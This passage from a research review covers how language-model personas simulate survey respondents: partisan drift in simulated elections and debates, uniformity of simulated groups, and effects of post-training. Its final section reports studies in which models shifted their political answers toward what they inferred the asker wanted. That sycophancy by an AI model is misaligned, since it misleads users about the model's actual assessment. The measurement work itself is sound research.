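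The researchers wrote each persona both as a short label and as a description of its principles several sentences long. The longer versions moved economic scores further toward the extremes in the larger models but made no difference in models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. Gemma 3 12B went from −2.73 with no persona to +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist. Changing the language often moved scores by only about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Small differences between models on the compass may therefore be due to such changes to the prompt, but a shift of nine points is too large to explain that way.

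### Life stories and the all-Democratic map

A longer description helps when it spells out the opinions the researcher wants. When a language model makes up the details, more text can make a simulation worse. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, simulated American presidential elections with 1,000 personas per state, and repeated the exercise with four levels of detail:

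- *Census only*: age, sex, race and state, drawn from real joint distributions without any use of a language model.
- *Objective details*: income, education, occupation and the like, which a model picked from fixed categories.
- *Subjective details*: political affiliation, leisure preferences and similar attributes, which a model filled in freely.
- *Free description*: a life story that a model wrote from the census attributes.

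When Llama 3.1 70B was used both to write persona details and to simulate the votes, personas built only from census data came closest to the real 2024 results. Each time more model-written detail was added, the simulated vote moved further left, until Democrats won every state. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, whose results were probably in the training data. A small shift can change the winner in close states, but it takes a large one to flip states that Republicans win by wide margins.

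Beyond voting, personas with more invented detail were also more likely to choose an environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. There are no human answers to compare these choices with, so the results show a change in taste but not whether it is an error.

Since the voting model and the census attributes stayed the same, the added text must have started the shift. The writer may have made too many personas Democrats, so that even a voting model that followed its instructions perfectly would produce a Democratic landslide. The lean would then come from the persona text. Or the writer may have added details with no obvious politics that the voting model treated as signs of a Democrat, in which case the lean would come from the voting model.

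There is some support for each explanation. The subjective template asked for a political affiliation, which gave the model writing the personas a direct way to skew the vote. The free descriptions were also unusually cheerful, with many words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and very little about hardship. A voter model might associate that tone with one party. The bias persisted when Li and colleagues gave each model's personas to the other models to answer for, so the text can carry it from one model to another. But most of the models leaned left themselves, so this result doesn't show that the text alone caused the bias. One exception, the Yi-34B chat model, leaned clearly to the right when it simulated the 2020 election, so the choice of model matters too.

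One could separate the two explanations by counting the party affiliations in the persona texts and comparing them with each state's real electorate. Rerunning the election with every mention of politics deleted would show how much the remaining details contribute.

In the Korean survey, adding model-written life stories made GPT-6-sol's personas much less likely to favour renewables over recycling, so such biographies do not always push answers to the left.

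The census-only result is also evidence on whether models respond too weakly to demographic attributes. Here they responded well enough to produce the most realistic map, but the attributes included the state, which strongly predicts how people vote. In the Korean survey, where the attributes predicted opinion less well, adding them removed only about a quarter of the average error. A weak response to demographics therefore seems to be a real problem when the attributes are poor predictors of the answer, which is also when the answer is hardest for anyone to guess.

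### Role-play that lasts several turns

A model might answer a questionnaire cautiously but show a different political lean when playing a role. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tests this with 20 four-stage scenarios. In one, about a new rule on gender in sport, the model plays a parent whose daughter, a team captain, thinks the situation is unfair but is afraid to speak. At each stage, the model writes its private thoughts and then its response, under growing pressure to take a side. Three other language models rate the text on ten values, such as egalitarianism and respect for tradition, and their ratings are combined into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

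Seven of the eight models averaged between 25 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −8, but its scores varied so much that this average wasn't statistically different from zero. The paper gives −18 and −23 for Grok elsewhere.

However, when Khetan and Khetan had the judges rate a deliberately balanced answer, it scored 15.5 rather than zero. Measured from that neutral point, the seven models leaned left by 9 to 23 points, and Grok leaned right by about 23. Versions of GPT, Claude and Grok also served as the three judges, though their ratings agreed closely.

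Under pressure, the models' answers became firmer but their positions changed little. Commitment to a position rose from 3.1 out of 5 when the researchers asked about the subject directly to 4.5 during the role-play. The average score changed by only 0.6 points between the first stage and the last, and the largest change, in Grok, was 8.4 points to the right. The models also did not take the left-wing side on every issue. None of the eight supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools, and Claude was among those opposing a $25 minimum wage.

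This stability is weak evidence that the lean can survive an assigned identity, because the scenarios give the model a situation but no identity that conflicts with its default. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that they can't fully separate the model's tendencies from those of the character it plays. Making the worried parent a committed conservative, and then a committed liberal, would be a much better test.

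### Partisans who change their minds

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had a language model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, including their views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A Republican and a Democrat then debated each subject with a third participant, whose only instruction was "You are an American". This participant stood in for the model's default. Before the debate and after each round, all three rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. The researchers kept the ratings out of the conversation, so no participant could see them.

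In the main experiments, with GPT-3.5, the third participant's view hardly changed, and the partisans moved toward it. On three subjects that view was close to the Democrat's, so the Republican moved more. On immigration it was between the two partisans' views, and both moved to the middle. The drift continued when the researchers removed the third participant. It also occurred between two Republicans, who became more moderate, whereas people in like-minded groups often become more extreme.

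To test the cause, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the default of another model, Mistral 7B, by training it on 2,000 of its own answers written in the role of a partisan. After Republican training, its default rating of racism at the end of a debate fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 0.4, depending on the training method. The partisan characters kept their original life stories, but their ratings also moved in the direction of the training. This is stronger evidence than the drift alone that something in the network biases its characters' ratings. It isn't conclusive, since the training may also have changed how the model portrays Republicans and Democrats.

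Later experiments have only partly confirmed the result. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) used five other models, more specific questions, and a separate model to score what each participant said. Again, Republicans moved toward the neutral and Democratic positions while Democrats stayed where they were. But like-minded participants became more extreme on some subjects, as people do. Stating the participants' gender also had an effect. For example, female Democrats moved further left when told they were debating men. Each condition had only ten debates, so these smaller effects need to be replicated.

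Jang and colleagues used the same debate procedure with their Korean personas and six current models, placing three personas on each side of a policy question. With GPT-6-sol, 35–50% of the personas changed sides over three rounds. They changed sides about as much when each could see only its own earlier contributions, and in five of the six models this condition produced nearly the same final split as a real debate. Persuasion therefore can't explain most of the changes. Repeating the survey question without discussion changed some answers but left the groups close to an even split.

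Jang and colleagues report that the groups finished on the side most personas had chosen in the private survey, which was not always the model's default. On climate strategy and climate technology, that side was the opposite of what GPT-6-sol chose with no persona or when told only that it was a South Korean citizen. On these questions, the text of the detailed Korean personas had already moved their usual answer away from the default, and the debaters moved toward that answer.

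In *Physics of Agents* (2026), communities of interacting agents moved to the right over eight rounds in three of four models, which is another reason not to expect every debate to drift left. GPT-4o-mini started on the left, but the share of its communities leaning right rose from 30% to 37%. With Gemma-3n-E4B, the share rose from 75% to 96%. The experiment tracked each community's overall opinion, so it doesn't directly repeat the debates between partisans.

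In the Korean experiment, about half the personas abandoned their starting position when the prompt didn't mention it. Restating the position in a single line sharply reduced this drift in every model, as did having the persona argue for it in an opening turn. Much of the apparent drift toward the model's own opinion may therefore result from leaving the persona's position out of the prompt. This can't fully explain the older result, because Taubenfeld and colleagues' life stories did include the partisans' views. Repeating a position is also a problem for persuasion research, because it keeps the persona from changing its mind even when a real person would have.

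## Why simulated groups come out too uniform

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why personas answer too much alike. The training objective may favour the most common answer, and the text about a group may come mostly from people outside it. A short profile may also leave out most of what makes people differ, and post-training may narrow the range of answers. The evidence is weakest for the training objective. Short profiles and post-training each explain part of the uniformity, but post-training can also exaggerate the differences between the same groups.

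### Does training reward the commonest answer?

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, argue that simulated groups come out too uniform because of how models are trained. Training adjusts a model to give more probability to the text that actually came next. They reason that this rewards the most likely output and so erases differences within a group, such as those between Black and white women. They expect newer models trained in the same way to have the same problem.

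The usual penalty is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Suppose 70% of a group answers yes to a question and 30% answers no. If a model gives yes a probability of *q*, its average loss is

loss = −0.7 ln(*q*) − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

At *q* = 0.70, the loss is 0.61 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. At *q* = 0.99, it rises to 1.39, because the large penalty on every "no" outweighs the small reduction on every "yes". That is worse than the 0.69 from a coin flip, or *q* = 0.50. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is lowest at exactly *q* = 0.70. With any number of options, the loss is lowest when the predicted distribution matches the true one, because the average loss equals the entropy of the true answers, which the model can't change, plus a term that is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise.

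Log loss therefore penalizes a model that always gives the most common answer, so the argument that the training objective makes simulated groups too uniform needs another premise. Wang and colleagues point out that online text rarely identifies its author's group. A model might then learn everyone's answers mixed together rather than each group's own. But this mixture is at least as varied as the groups are on average, so learning it would blur the differences between groups without reducing the average variety within them. Two other explanations are possible, though neither makes the objective itself the cause. People may publish a narrower range of views than they hold, or the narrowing may happen after this stage of training, when developers post-train the model or users sample from it at a low temperature.

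Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, tested what likelihood training does when the training data include the group's answers. They fine-tuned four base models on 3,229 Pew questions, using the percentage of each group that chose each option. Their loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's, has the same minimum as log loss. They then tested the models on about 500 Pew questions from other surveys, again measuring the Wasserstein distance between a model's distribution and a group's.

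| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt, no further training | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| After training on survey data | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

The smaller base models did little better than giving every option the same probability, which scored 0.178. Resampling the human respondents scored 0.031, which is about the best a model could do.

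The researchers also trained a model on only the most common answer in each group, which worked worst. Repeating each answer in proportion to the number of people who gave it, which is close to how models learn from ordinary text, worked much better. So likelihood training can teach a model a distribution of opinions if the data contain one. But the distance combines errors in the average with errors in the spread, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from less compression.

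The training also made the model's answers depend on the group label. Real groups with similar levels of education give similar answers. The trained Llama-2-7B reproduced this pattern, even for education levels missing from its training data, but the base model did not. For age groups, the trained model achieved about 45% of the possible improvement, although the survey data used to train it had no breakdown by age.

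### A hundred women and one prompt

To measure compression, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. The participants wrote free-text answers to questions about politics, what it is like to belong to their group, and whether certain messages are offensive. Four models from 2023 answered as members of the same groups, each giving 100 answers per group.

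The models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every group and on nearly all four measures, which covered wording, meaning and position on a five-point scale. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the scale's five points across 100 answers. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. One human participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter complicated.

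People placed their own answers on the five-point scale, while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. This may explain some of the difference on that scale, but it can't explain the similar results for wording and meaning.

The cause is harder to establish. A hundred real women differ in things such as age, party and income, but the model received the same instruction 100 times, to speak from the perspective of a woman living in America. The prompt may therefore explain some of the uniformity. All four models had been trained to follow instructions, so the study has no base model for comparison. One of them, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was trained on examples without moralising replies and still gave uniform answers. Moralising replies in the training data are therefore unlikely to explain all of the uniformity, but other parts of post-training could be responsible. Wang and colleagues suggest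 that alignment made the GPT models especially uniform.

### What a higher temperature can add

Raising the temperature makes unlikely answers more common, but when Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, it remained less varied than people on three of four measures. It matched them on the fourth, the use of unusual words and phrases, only at 1.4, where its answers degenerated into nonsense. This suggests that varied answers are not merely unlikely under the usual settings.

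Raising the temperature works better when the model only has to choose an option, but it can distort the average. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. A temperature of *T* raises each option's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives the five points of a scale 5%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 50%, for an average of 4.15. At *T* = 2, these become about 11%, 11%, 16%, 27% and 35%, and the average falls to 3.64, so the simulated group becomes more moderate as well as more varied.

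Abels and colleagues correct for this with an extra factor that tilts the distribution back:

*q*ₖ ∝ *p*ₖ^(1/*T*) × exp(*β r*ₖ)

Here *p*ₖ is the original probability of option *k*, *r*ₖ is its position on the scale, and *β* is the number that restores the original average. The researchers chose *T* for each question using human answers to the other questions, and the corrected spread was much closer to the human one. The method can't change the spread on a yes-or-no question, because the average determines it.

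More spread also doesn't mean more realistic individuals, as Bang and colleagues' repeated surveys showed.

### Text about a group by people outside it

Text that mentions a blind person is often written by someone who can see. Wang and colleagues argue that prompts naming an identity therefore lead models to produce what outsiders say about a group. To test this, they collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating those members, then checked which set the models' answers resembled more. They used four models and six measures of similarity.

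On the question about what life is like for the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the political questions, the counts for the same three groups were 15, 27 and 32 of 48. The models' answers for women and Generation Z were also closer to outsiders' imitations in slightly more than half of the political comparisons. Judgements about offensive messages showed no such effect. Many of these comparisons use the same answers, so they amount to far fewer than 24 or 48 independent tests.

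Some of the models' answers read like an outsider's. Prompted to answer as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 began its opinion on immigration by writing that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. A real person with impaired vision would have little reason to mention this.

White people must have written much of the training text, but Wang and colleagues suggest that white writers rarely mention being white, so the phrase "white person" comes disproportionately from others. This fits the idea that the label leads models to reproduce outsiders' descriptions, but the researchers didn't examine the training text. Alternatively, outsiders and models may both exaggerate the one attribute they have been told about.

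The researchers then replaced the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, because people's writing appears with their names more often than with demographic labels. For Black men and women, this usually brought the answers closer to those of real members of the group, though there were exceptions in Llama 2. Names typical of white men and women helped less. The result supports the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because a name also draws less attention to race, so the model may simply have written less about being Black.

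Text by outsiders would mainly explain stereotyped answers and exaggerated differences between groups. It explains compression less well, because outsiders disagree too. It would cause compression only if their descriptions of a group were more alike than the group's own opinions. That may be true of some stereotypes, but this comparison doesn't test it.

### Answering with the group average

A profile says little about most opinions. Two retired white women in Texas who vote Republican can disagree about banks, abortion or whether to trust their neighbours. A model that knows only the profile might give both of them the average answer for such women. The law of total variance shows how much variety this would remove. If *Y* is an answer and *X* is the profile, then

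Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *X*)]

The first term is the variance between the averages of different profiles, and the second is the average variance among people who share a profile. If the attributes explain 10% of the variance in people's answers, a model that always gives the correct average for each profile keeps the first term and loses the second. Its answers have 10% of the human variance and about 32% (√0.10) of the human standard deviation.

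Giving each persona the average answer for its profile could by itself make a simulated group much too uniform. This would be consistent with the silicon samples that had 24% of the human standard deviation on the World Values Survey, if their profiles explained about 6% of the variance in human answers. The average minimises the expected squared error for someone known only by their profile, but a set of averages leaves out the differences between people who share a profile.

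This explanation can be tested. Since the averages are correct, the gaps between groups should be correct too, and the total variance in the simulated answers should be no larger than the variance that the profile explains among real people.

### 14,000 matched Europeans

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) contradicts both predictions. Suchecki and Florès built a persona for each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, without using a model to write any part of the profiles. Each persona used the respondent's real answers about 31 attributes: their country, nine facts such as age and health, and 21 personal values such as following rules or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 other questions from the survey as each persona.

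The researchers used the same attributes and regression method to predict the people's and the models' answers. The table shows averages over the 15 questions, with each variance given as a multiple of the total human variance. The last row shows what a model would produce if it always gave the average answer for the profile.

| Source | Explained by the profile | Not explained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
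| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |
| Correct averages only | 0.192 | 0 | 0.192 |

Both models exaggerated the differences between groups and understated the differences within them. The profile accounted for 3.2 times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's, so neither model was simply giving the human averages. Variation among personas that the profile didn't explain was only 32% of the human amount for Gemini and 18% for GPT-5-mini. This is how Gemini's answers could have 87% of the human variance overall while personas with similar profiles were still far too alike.

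Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. The models gave most weight to whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. When the question was whether children should learn obedience, the persona's attitude to following rules accounted for about two-thirds of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, and the profile alone produced more variation than people showed in total. When the question was about personal responsibility for climate change, caring for nature accounted for 62% of GPT-5-mini's predictable variation, compared with 25% of people's. A person's country predicted the real answers better, but it affected the model much less.

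The layout of the prompt may have contributed, because the values always came immediately before the question and the researchers didn't try another order. Measurement error in the human survey is a less likely explanation. People sometimes tick a box carelessly, which makes them look less predictable than they are, but noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in their answers to a typical question to account for the whole gap with GPT-5-mini.

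The question about interest in politics produced the opposite pattern, with the profile explaining less of the variance in answers among personas than among real people. 89% of GPT-5-mini's personas and 80% of Gemini's were "quite interested", compared with 33% of real respondents. Only 0.1% of the simulated respondents were not at all interested, compared with a fifth of the real ones. A strong default answer could cause this, although the study didn't ask the models the question without a persona.

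The models also weren't very good at predicting individuals. After the overall averages were aligned, their answers were closer to the answer expected from the profile than a typical real person's answer was. But they correlated with the matched person's answer at only 0.28 and 0.26, compared with 0.44 for the regression trained on human answers. So the models' errors came from wrong inferences about what the available information implied, as well as from missing information about each person.

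### Asking again and hiding attributes

Suchecki and Florès then ran two experiments with GPT-5-mini and 1,000 of the personas. In one, each persona answered every question three times in separate conversations. The variance between repeated answers was 0.098 on the same scale, which is 12% of the variance that the profile leaves unexplained among people and about two-thirds of the variance it leaves unexplained in GPT-5-mini. Most of the little individuality in the original answers therefore seems to have been random variation between runs.

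The other experiment hid the three attributes that had mattered most for each question, either by deleting them or by marking them "not recorded". If missing information causes uniformity, the answers should become more alike, and on average they did. Deleting the attributes reduced the total variance by 30% and raised the share of personas choosing the most common option from 45% to 55%. For life satisfaction, hiding income, health and employment removed about 90% of the variation explained by the profile.

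When the three leading attributes were removed from the profile, GPT-5-mini also relied more heavily on the other 28. The share of the human variance they explained rose from 0.184 to 0.230. On both immigration questions, the shorter profile explained more variance than the full one, largely because GPT-5-mini relied on the persona's openness to new experiences instead.

Adding detail to persona prompts can make a simulated population more varied overall without making people who share a profile differ as real people do. The added variety comes from attributes the researcher supplied, and the model may still give them too much weight.

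### Interviews, life stories and values

A long interview can supply much of what a short profile leaves out. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a model answer surveys as each person, using the transcripts. On the General Social Survey, the simulated people matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. This is strong evidence that models can use detailed information about a person. But the 85% figure doesn't measure how varied the answers were, and an interview may reveal opinions that the survey then asks about.

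Simulations built on rich data haven't always worked so well. Suchecki and Florès cite a set of 19 preregistered studies in which simulated people's answers correlated at only about 0.2 with those of the real individuals they were modeled on, and varied too little. More data made the differences among the simulated people more realistic but didn't make their exact answers more accurate.

Interviewing thousands of people defeats much of the purpose of a silicon sample, so Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, used models to generate fictional interviews. Base models answered questions from an oral-history project one at a time, with all the earlier answers in the prompt. A second model rejected answers that contradicted the story or contained irrelevant text or computer code. The resulting 40,000 life stories averaged about 2,500 tokens, and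 some were ten times as long as those from an earlier method. The researchers then gave each character a questionnaire to determine its age, party and other attributes, and matched the characters to real survey respondents.

Their main test was how Democrats and Republicans see each other, which is a good way to distinguish a group's own views from outsiders' ideas of them. In one Pew survey, Democrats rated Democrats about 1.6 points more favourably than Republicans rated them. Kang and colleagues report that their personas reproduced such differences better than short profiles or the earlier life stories did, and reduced the distance from human answers by 87% in the best case. Both the length and the consistency of the stories contributed.

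These invented lives can restore variety, but a character may share little with the matched respondent beyond a few attributes, such as age and party. The results also depend on who writes the biographies. In Li, Chen and colleagues' simulated elections, model-written biographies turned every state Democratic. Kang and colleagues chose base models because they found these kept a wider range of tone, moral judgement and political leaning than chat models.

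Abels and colleagues used information more closely related to the opinions they wanted to simulate. They took real respondents' answers to the survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and turned each one into a short description of what the person values. They then had twelve current models answer other World Values Survey questions as these personas, for ten countries including Ghana, Japan, Jordan and the United Kingdom.

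Value-based personas predicted national averages more accurately than country names or demographic profiles for most combinations of model and country. The gains were largest for Ghana and other countries that models usually represent poorly. Adding nationality helped demographic personas a great deal but made only a modest difference to value-based ones. Describing the values in words worked better than giving the model the raw survey answers.

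Even so, the answers varied less than people's until the researchers adjusted the probabilities, so missing information explains only part of the uniformity. The method also requires an existing survey of the country's values, which makes it more useful for adding questions to a survey than for replacing one.

### What post-training does to a persona's answers

Post-training might weaken the effect of personas by making a model answer everything as the same polite assistant. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters before and after post-training. They changed one of 57 attributes at a time, such as age or willingness to take risks, and measured the change in the model's preference between two answers in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the first answer.

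Depending on the model, persona effects after post-training averaged between 0.76 and 4.96 times their size in the base model, so post-training does not cause a general loss of response to personas. The changes also differed greatly between attributes. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training, which uses examples of good replies, strengthened persona effects in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three kinds of task.

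In the three models where the researchers could separate the training stages, this first stage changed the effects of some attributes more than others. The next stage, which trains a model to prefer better replies over worse ones, came closer to multiplying every effect by the same number. The same training can therefore produce a weak response to gender and a strong response to risk tolerance.

Post-training can increase the differences between simulated groups while reducing the variation within each group. Suppose that in a base model's simulations, 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement, and post-training multiplies all the log odds by five. Agreement moves to 88% and 12%, so the gap grows from 20 points to 77, while the variance within each group falls from 0.24 to 0.10. If the groups had started at 80% and 70%, they would end at 99.9% and 98.6%, and the gap would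 shrink from 10 points to 1.3. The same sharpening can therefore produce caricatures on questions that divide the groups and near-unanimity on questions where both lean the same way.

Zhou and colleagues' comparison with American survey data suggests that this happens. In six of eight comparisons, the model version that responded more to personas fitted the human answers worse, and that version was always a post-trained one. For Qwen2.5, the difference in loss reached 1.41 nats, nearly twice the added loss from answering 99% instead of 70% in the example at the start of this section. When the researchers used human answers to fit one temperature to each version, the more responsive version's loss was at most 0.005 nats higher. Most of the poorer fit therefore came from excessive certainty.

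The correction didn't fix the order of the groups, because changing the temperature can't change which of two groups agrees more. The models got the direction of real differences right only 57–70% of the time, compared with 95% for two halves of the human sample. The base models were right 54–70% of the time, and post-training made a significant difference only in Llama 3.1, which improved. Post-training can explain much of the compression and some of the exaggeration in these models, but not why they put groups in the wrong order.

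Suh and colleagues found similar certainty in the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which put most of its probability on a single answer letter, such as "A". Training on survey data spread its answers out and brought them much closer to people's. The chat model was still less accurate than the base model after the same training, especially on questions from the General Social Survey, a separate American survey. Researchers who can train a model therefore have an advantage if they start from a base model. Without that training, base models may give varied answers that have little to do with the group in the prompt.

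Traits can also have less effect when they are part of a long profile. When Zhou and colleagues added one trait to a full life profile, it changed the base models' answers only 2–10% as much as it did alone. The effects were small enough for rounding in the models' calculations to matter, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Training a model to play characters

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model specifically for role-play produces more varied personas. They used 1,144 fictional people, each described by 26 attributes, including hobbies, social class and personality. Eight post-trained models filled in a standard personality questionnaire as these characters. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 2,058 Americans and called the loss of variety "persona collapse".

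They measured coverage as the share of real respondents with at least one simulated person nearby, where "nearby" depends on how close together the real respondents are. They also calculated how many of the five answer options the personas effectively used, as 1/Σ*p*², where *p* is the share choosing each option. The result is 5 if the personas use all the options equally and 1 if they all choose the same one. The table follows two general models through additional training for role-play.

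| Model | Additional training | Coverage | Options used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.47 | 3.36 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | Literary characters | 0.16 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 0.64 | 3.23 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | Examples of role-play | 0.56 | 2.35 |
| HER-32B | Role-play examples, then reinforcement learning | 0.38 | 3.58 |

People used 3.69 options on average. Training on examples of role-play narrowed the answers of both general models. In the Llama version, 84% of answers were the middle option. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for replies that score well, brought the number of options HER-32B used close to the human average, but its personas resembled even fewer real people. Xiao and colleagues trained CoSER-Qwen-32B themselves to approximate HER-32B's intermediate stage, so the comparison between those two models is less exact than the others.

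Adding more personas hardly helped, and turning off Qwen3-32B's step-by-step reasoning did not change its coverage. The study shows that more training for role-play can make uniformity worse. It does not show how uniform the base models were, because all the starting models had already gone through post-training.

The personas also exaggerated the personality traits in their descriptions. In the models that followed the descriptions most closely, characters with high and low levels of a trait differed by more than 6 standard deviations, and in Qwen3-32B by 13.7. Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with ordinary differences between human groups, where 2 standard deviations already counts as huge. This comparison overstates the exaggeration, because the characters were chosen for having high or low levels of the trait. If we sorted people into thirds by their own scores on a normally distributed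 trait, the top and bottom thirds would differ by about 4.1 standard deviations. The gap in Qwen3-32B is still more than three times that.

Role-play training didn't always reduce variety. CoSER-Llama-8B gave the most uniform answers about personality but the most varied answers on 131 moral dilemmas, where it used effectively 4.27 of the five options. Yet a character's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's moral judgements, so varied answers were not evidence that the models distinguished between conservatives and liberals.

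## How question format and the presumed questioner shape the default

Even when a prompt assigns no identity, it contains a question, sets an answer format and implies a questioner. If changing any of these changes the model's answer, the default depends on the prompt as well as on the model. Researchers then need to specify which default they mean when they report how much of it remains under a persona.

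The prompt "You are a conservative Republican" assigns the model a persona, while "I am a conservative Republican" describes the user and leaves the model to answer as itself. Models often adjust their answers to suit the user, a tendency known as sycophancy, so a default answer may partly reflect the model's guess about who is asking.

### A conservative asker and a progressive one

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, measured how much models' political answers depend on who is asking. In April 2026 they gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and 1,540 questions from Pew's panel. When the prompt didn't describe the asker, all six models leaned left on all three. On the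 panel questions, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 57–63% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the two shorter tests and the 500 panel questions that most divide the parties, adding a sentence about the asker. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The questions and answer options stayed the same. The two stages produced 30,990 responses in total.

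| Asker | Divisive panel questions on which the model was closer to Democrats | How often models thought the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Not described | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

With a conservative asker, all six models were closer to Republicans on most of these questions. Five also moved to the right of centre on the compass. GPT-4o stayed on the left, moving from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to 2. An asker who claimed to be a university researcher auditing language models changed each model's share by no more than five points.

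Törnberg and Schimmel report that the conservative asker moved the models 8.0 times as far as the progressive one. The conservative asker had the larger effect on every model, but the size of the difference depends on the measure. The 8.0 is the average rightward shift, 0.081, divided by the average leftward shift, 0.010, which is close to zero. When they averaged four runs instead of using one, the leftward shift disappeared, which would make the ratio meaningless. Measured by the share of questions, the shifts were 28–62 points to the right and 10–17 to the left, a ratio of roughly three.

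Even that ratio partly reflects the starting point, because a model that starts at 74% can rise by only 26 points but can fall by 74. In log odds, which have no such limit, the midpoints of the ranges in the table give a rightward shift of about 1.9 and a leftward shift of about 1.1, so the conservative asker's effect is less than twice the size of the leftward shift.

### Does the presumed asker cause the lean?

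The last column of the table comes from a follow-up on the 30 most divisive questions, in which each model stated which answer the asker wanted to hear and then gave its own. When the prompt didn't describe the asker, the models named the answer more popular with Democrats 75% of the time and the one more popular with Republicans 11% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel infer that the usual test prompt already implies an asker who wants left-leaning answers, and that a substantial part of the measured lean may come from models accommodating that asker.

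The 75% isn't enough to establish this, because a model that leans left for some other reason might predict that the asker wants the answer it would give anyway. The models also didn't describe the asker as left-wing. When asked to identify the likely asker, they mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure in 94% of replies, but their average rating of that person's politics was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost at the midpoint of 4.

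Törnberg and Schimmel ran a better test by replacing the presumed researcher with a student doing civics homework, an ordinary American or a retiree who had received the survey in the mail. The student made almost no difference. The ordinary American and the retiree moved the answers away from those of Democrats by 0.035 and 0.032, compared with 0.469 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. GPT-5 alone accounted for about two-thirds of the change with the ordinary American. If the lean came mainly from accommodating a left-leaning academic, these askers should have removed much more of it, unless the models also associate retirees with a preference for Democratic answers.

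The researchers also rely on a correlation of 0.80, across the six models, between how far left a model starts and how far right it moves when the asker is conservative. They argue that a model with a firm ideology would resist this shift, so the correlation is a sign of accommodation. But the correlation would also be positive if a conservative asker brought all the models to roughly the same position, because those that started further left would have to move further. It would be positive, too, if the models took the opening sentence as an instruction to answer like a conservative. The wording "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" makes that reading easy.

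Introducing the asker as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also moved the answers to the right, though by less. This introduction is harder to mistake for a persona, so some of the shift is probably accommodation to the asker. The experiment doesn't show how much of the original lean is also accommodation.

### What each explanation predicts for a persona

A ceiling effect can explain why the progressive asker changed so little, but not why the models leaned left by default. If there is a ceiling, liberal personas should also move answers less than conservative ones when the default is liberal, and the difference should shrink when the default is near the middle. The results with political labels on the compass fit this pattern.

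Alternatively, a model may have its own political lean and also defer to the asker. If so, its answers as a conservative persona should stay partly liberal whoever is asking, but also shift toward the asker's politics.

If the model's lean comes entirely from accommodating the asker, the persona has no fixed lean to retain. A conservative persona should then answer like a real conservative when the asker clearly wants a realistic simulation. Any remaining error should be toward the asker's politics, making the persona too liberal with a progressive interviewer and too conservative with a conservative one.

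Accommodation to a presumed asker can change the retained share, *R*. Suppose 40% of a group supports a policy, the model's default is 80% and its persona answer is 60%, so *R* = (60 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.5. If accommodation added 10 points to both of the model's answers, then without it *R* would be (50 − 40)/(70 − 40), or 0.33. The added points don't cancel out because they change the model's answers but not the human figure.

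### Varying the asker and the persona together

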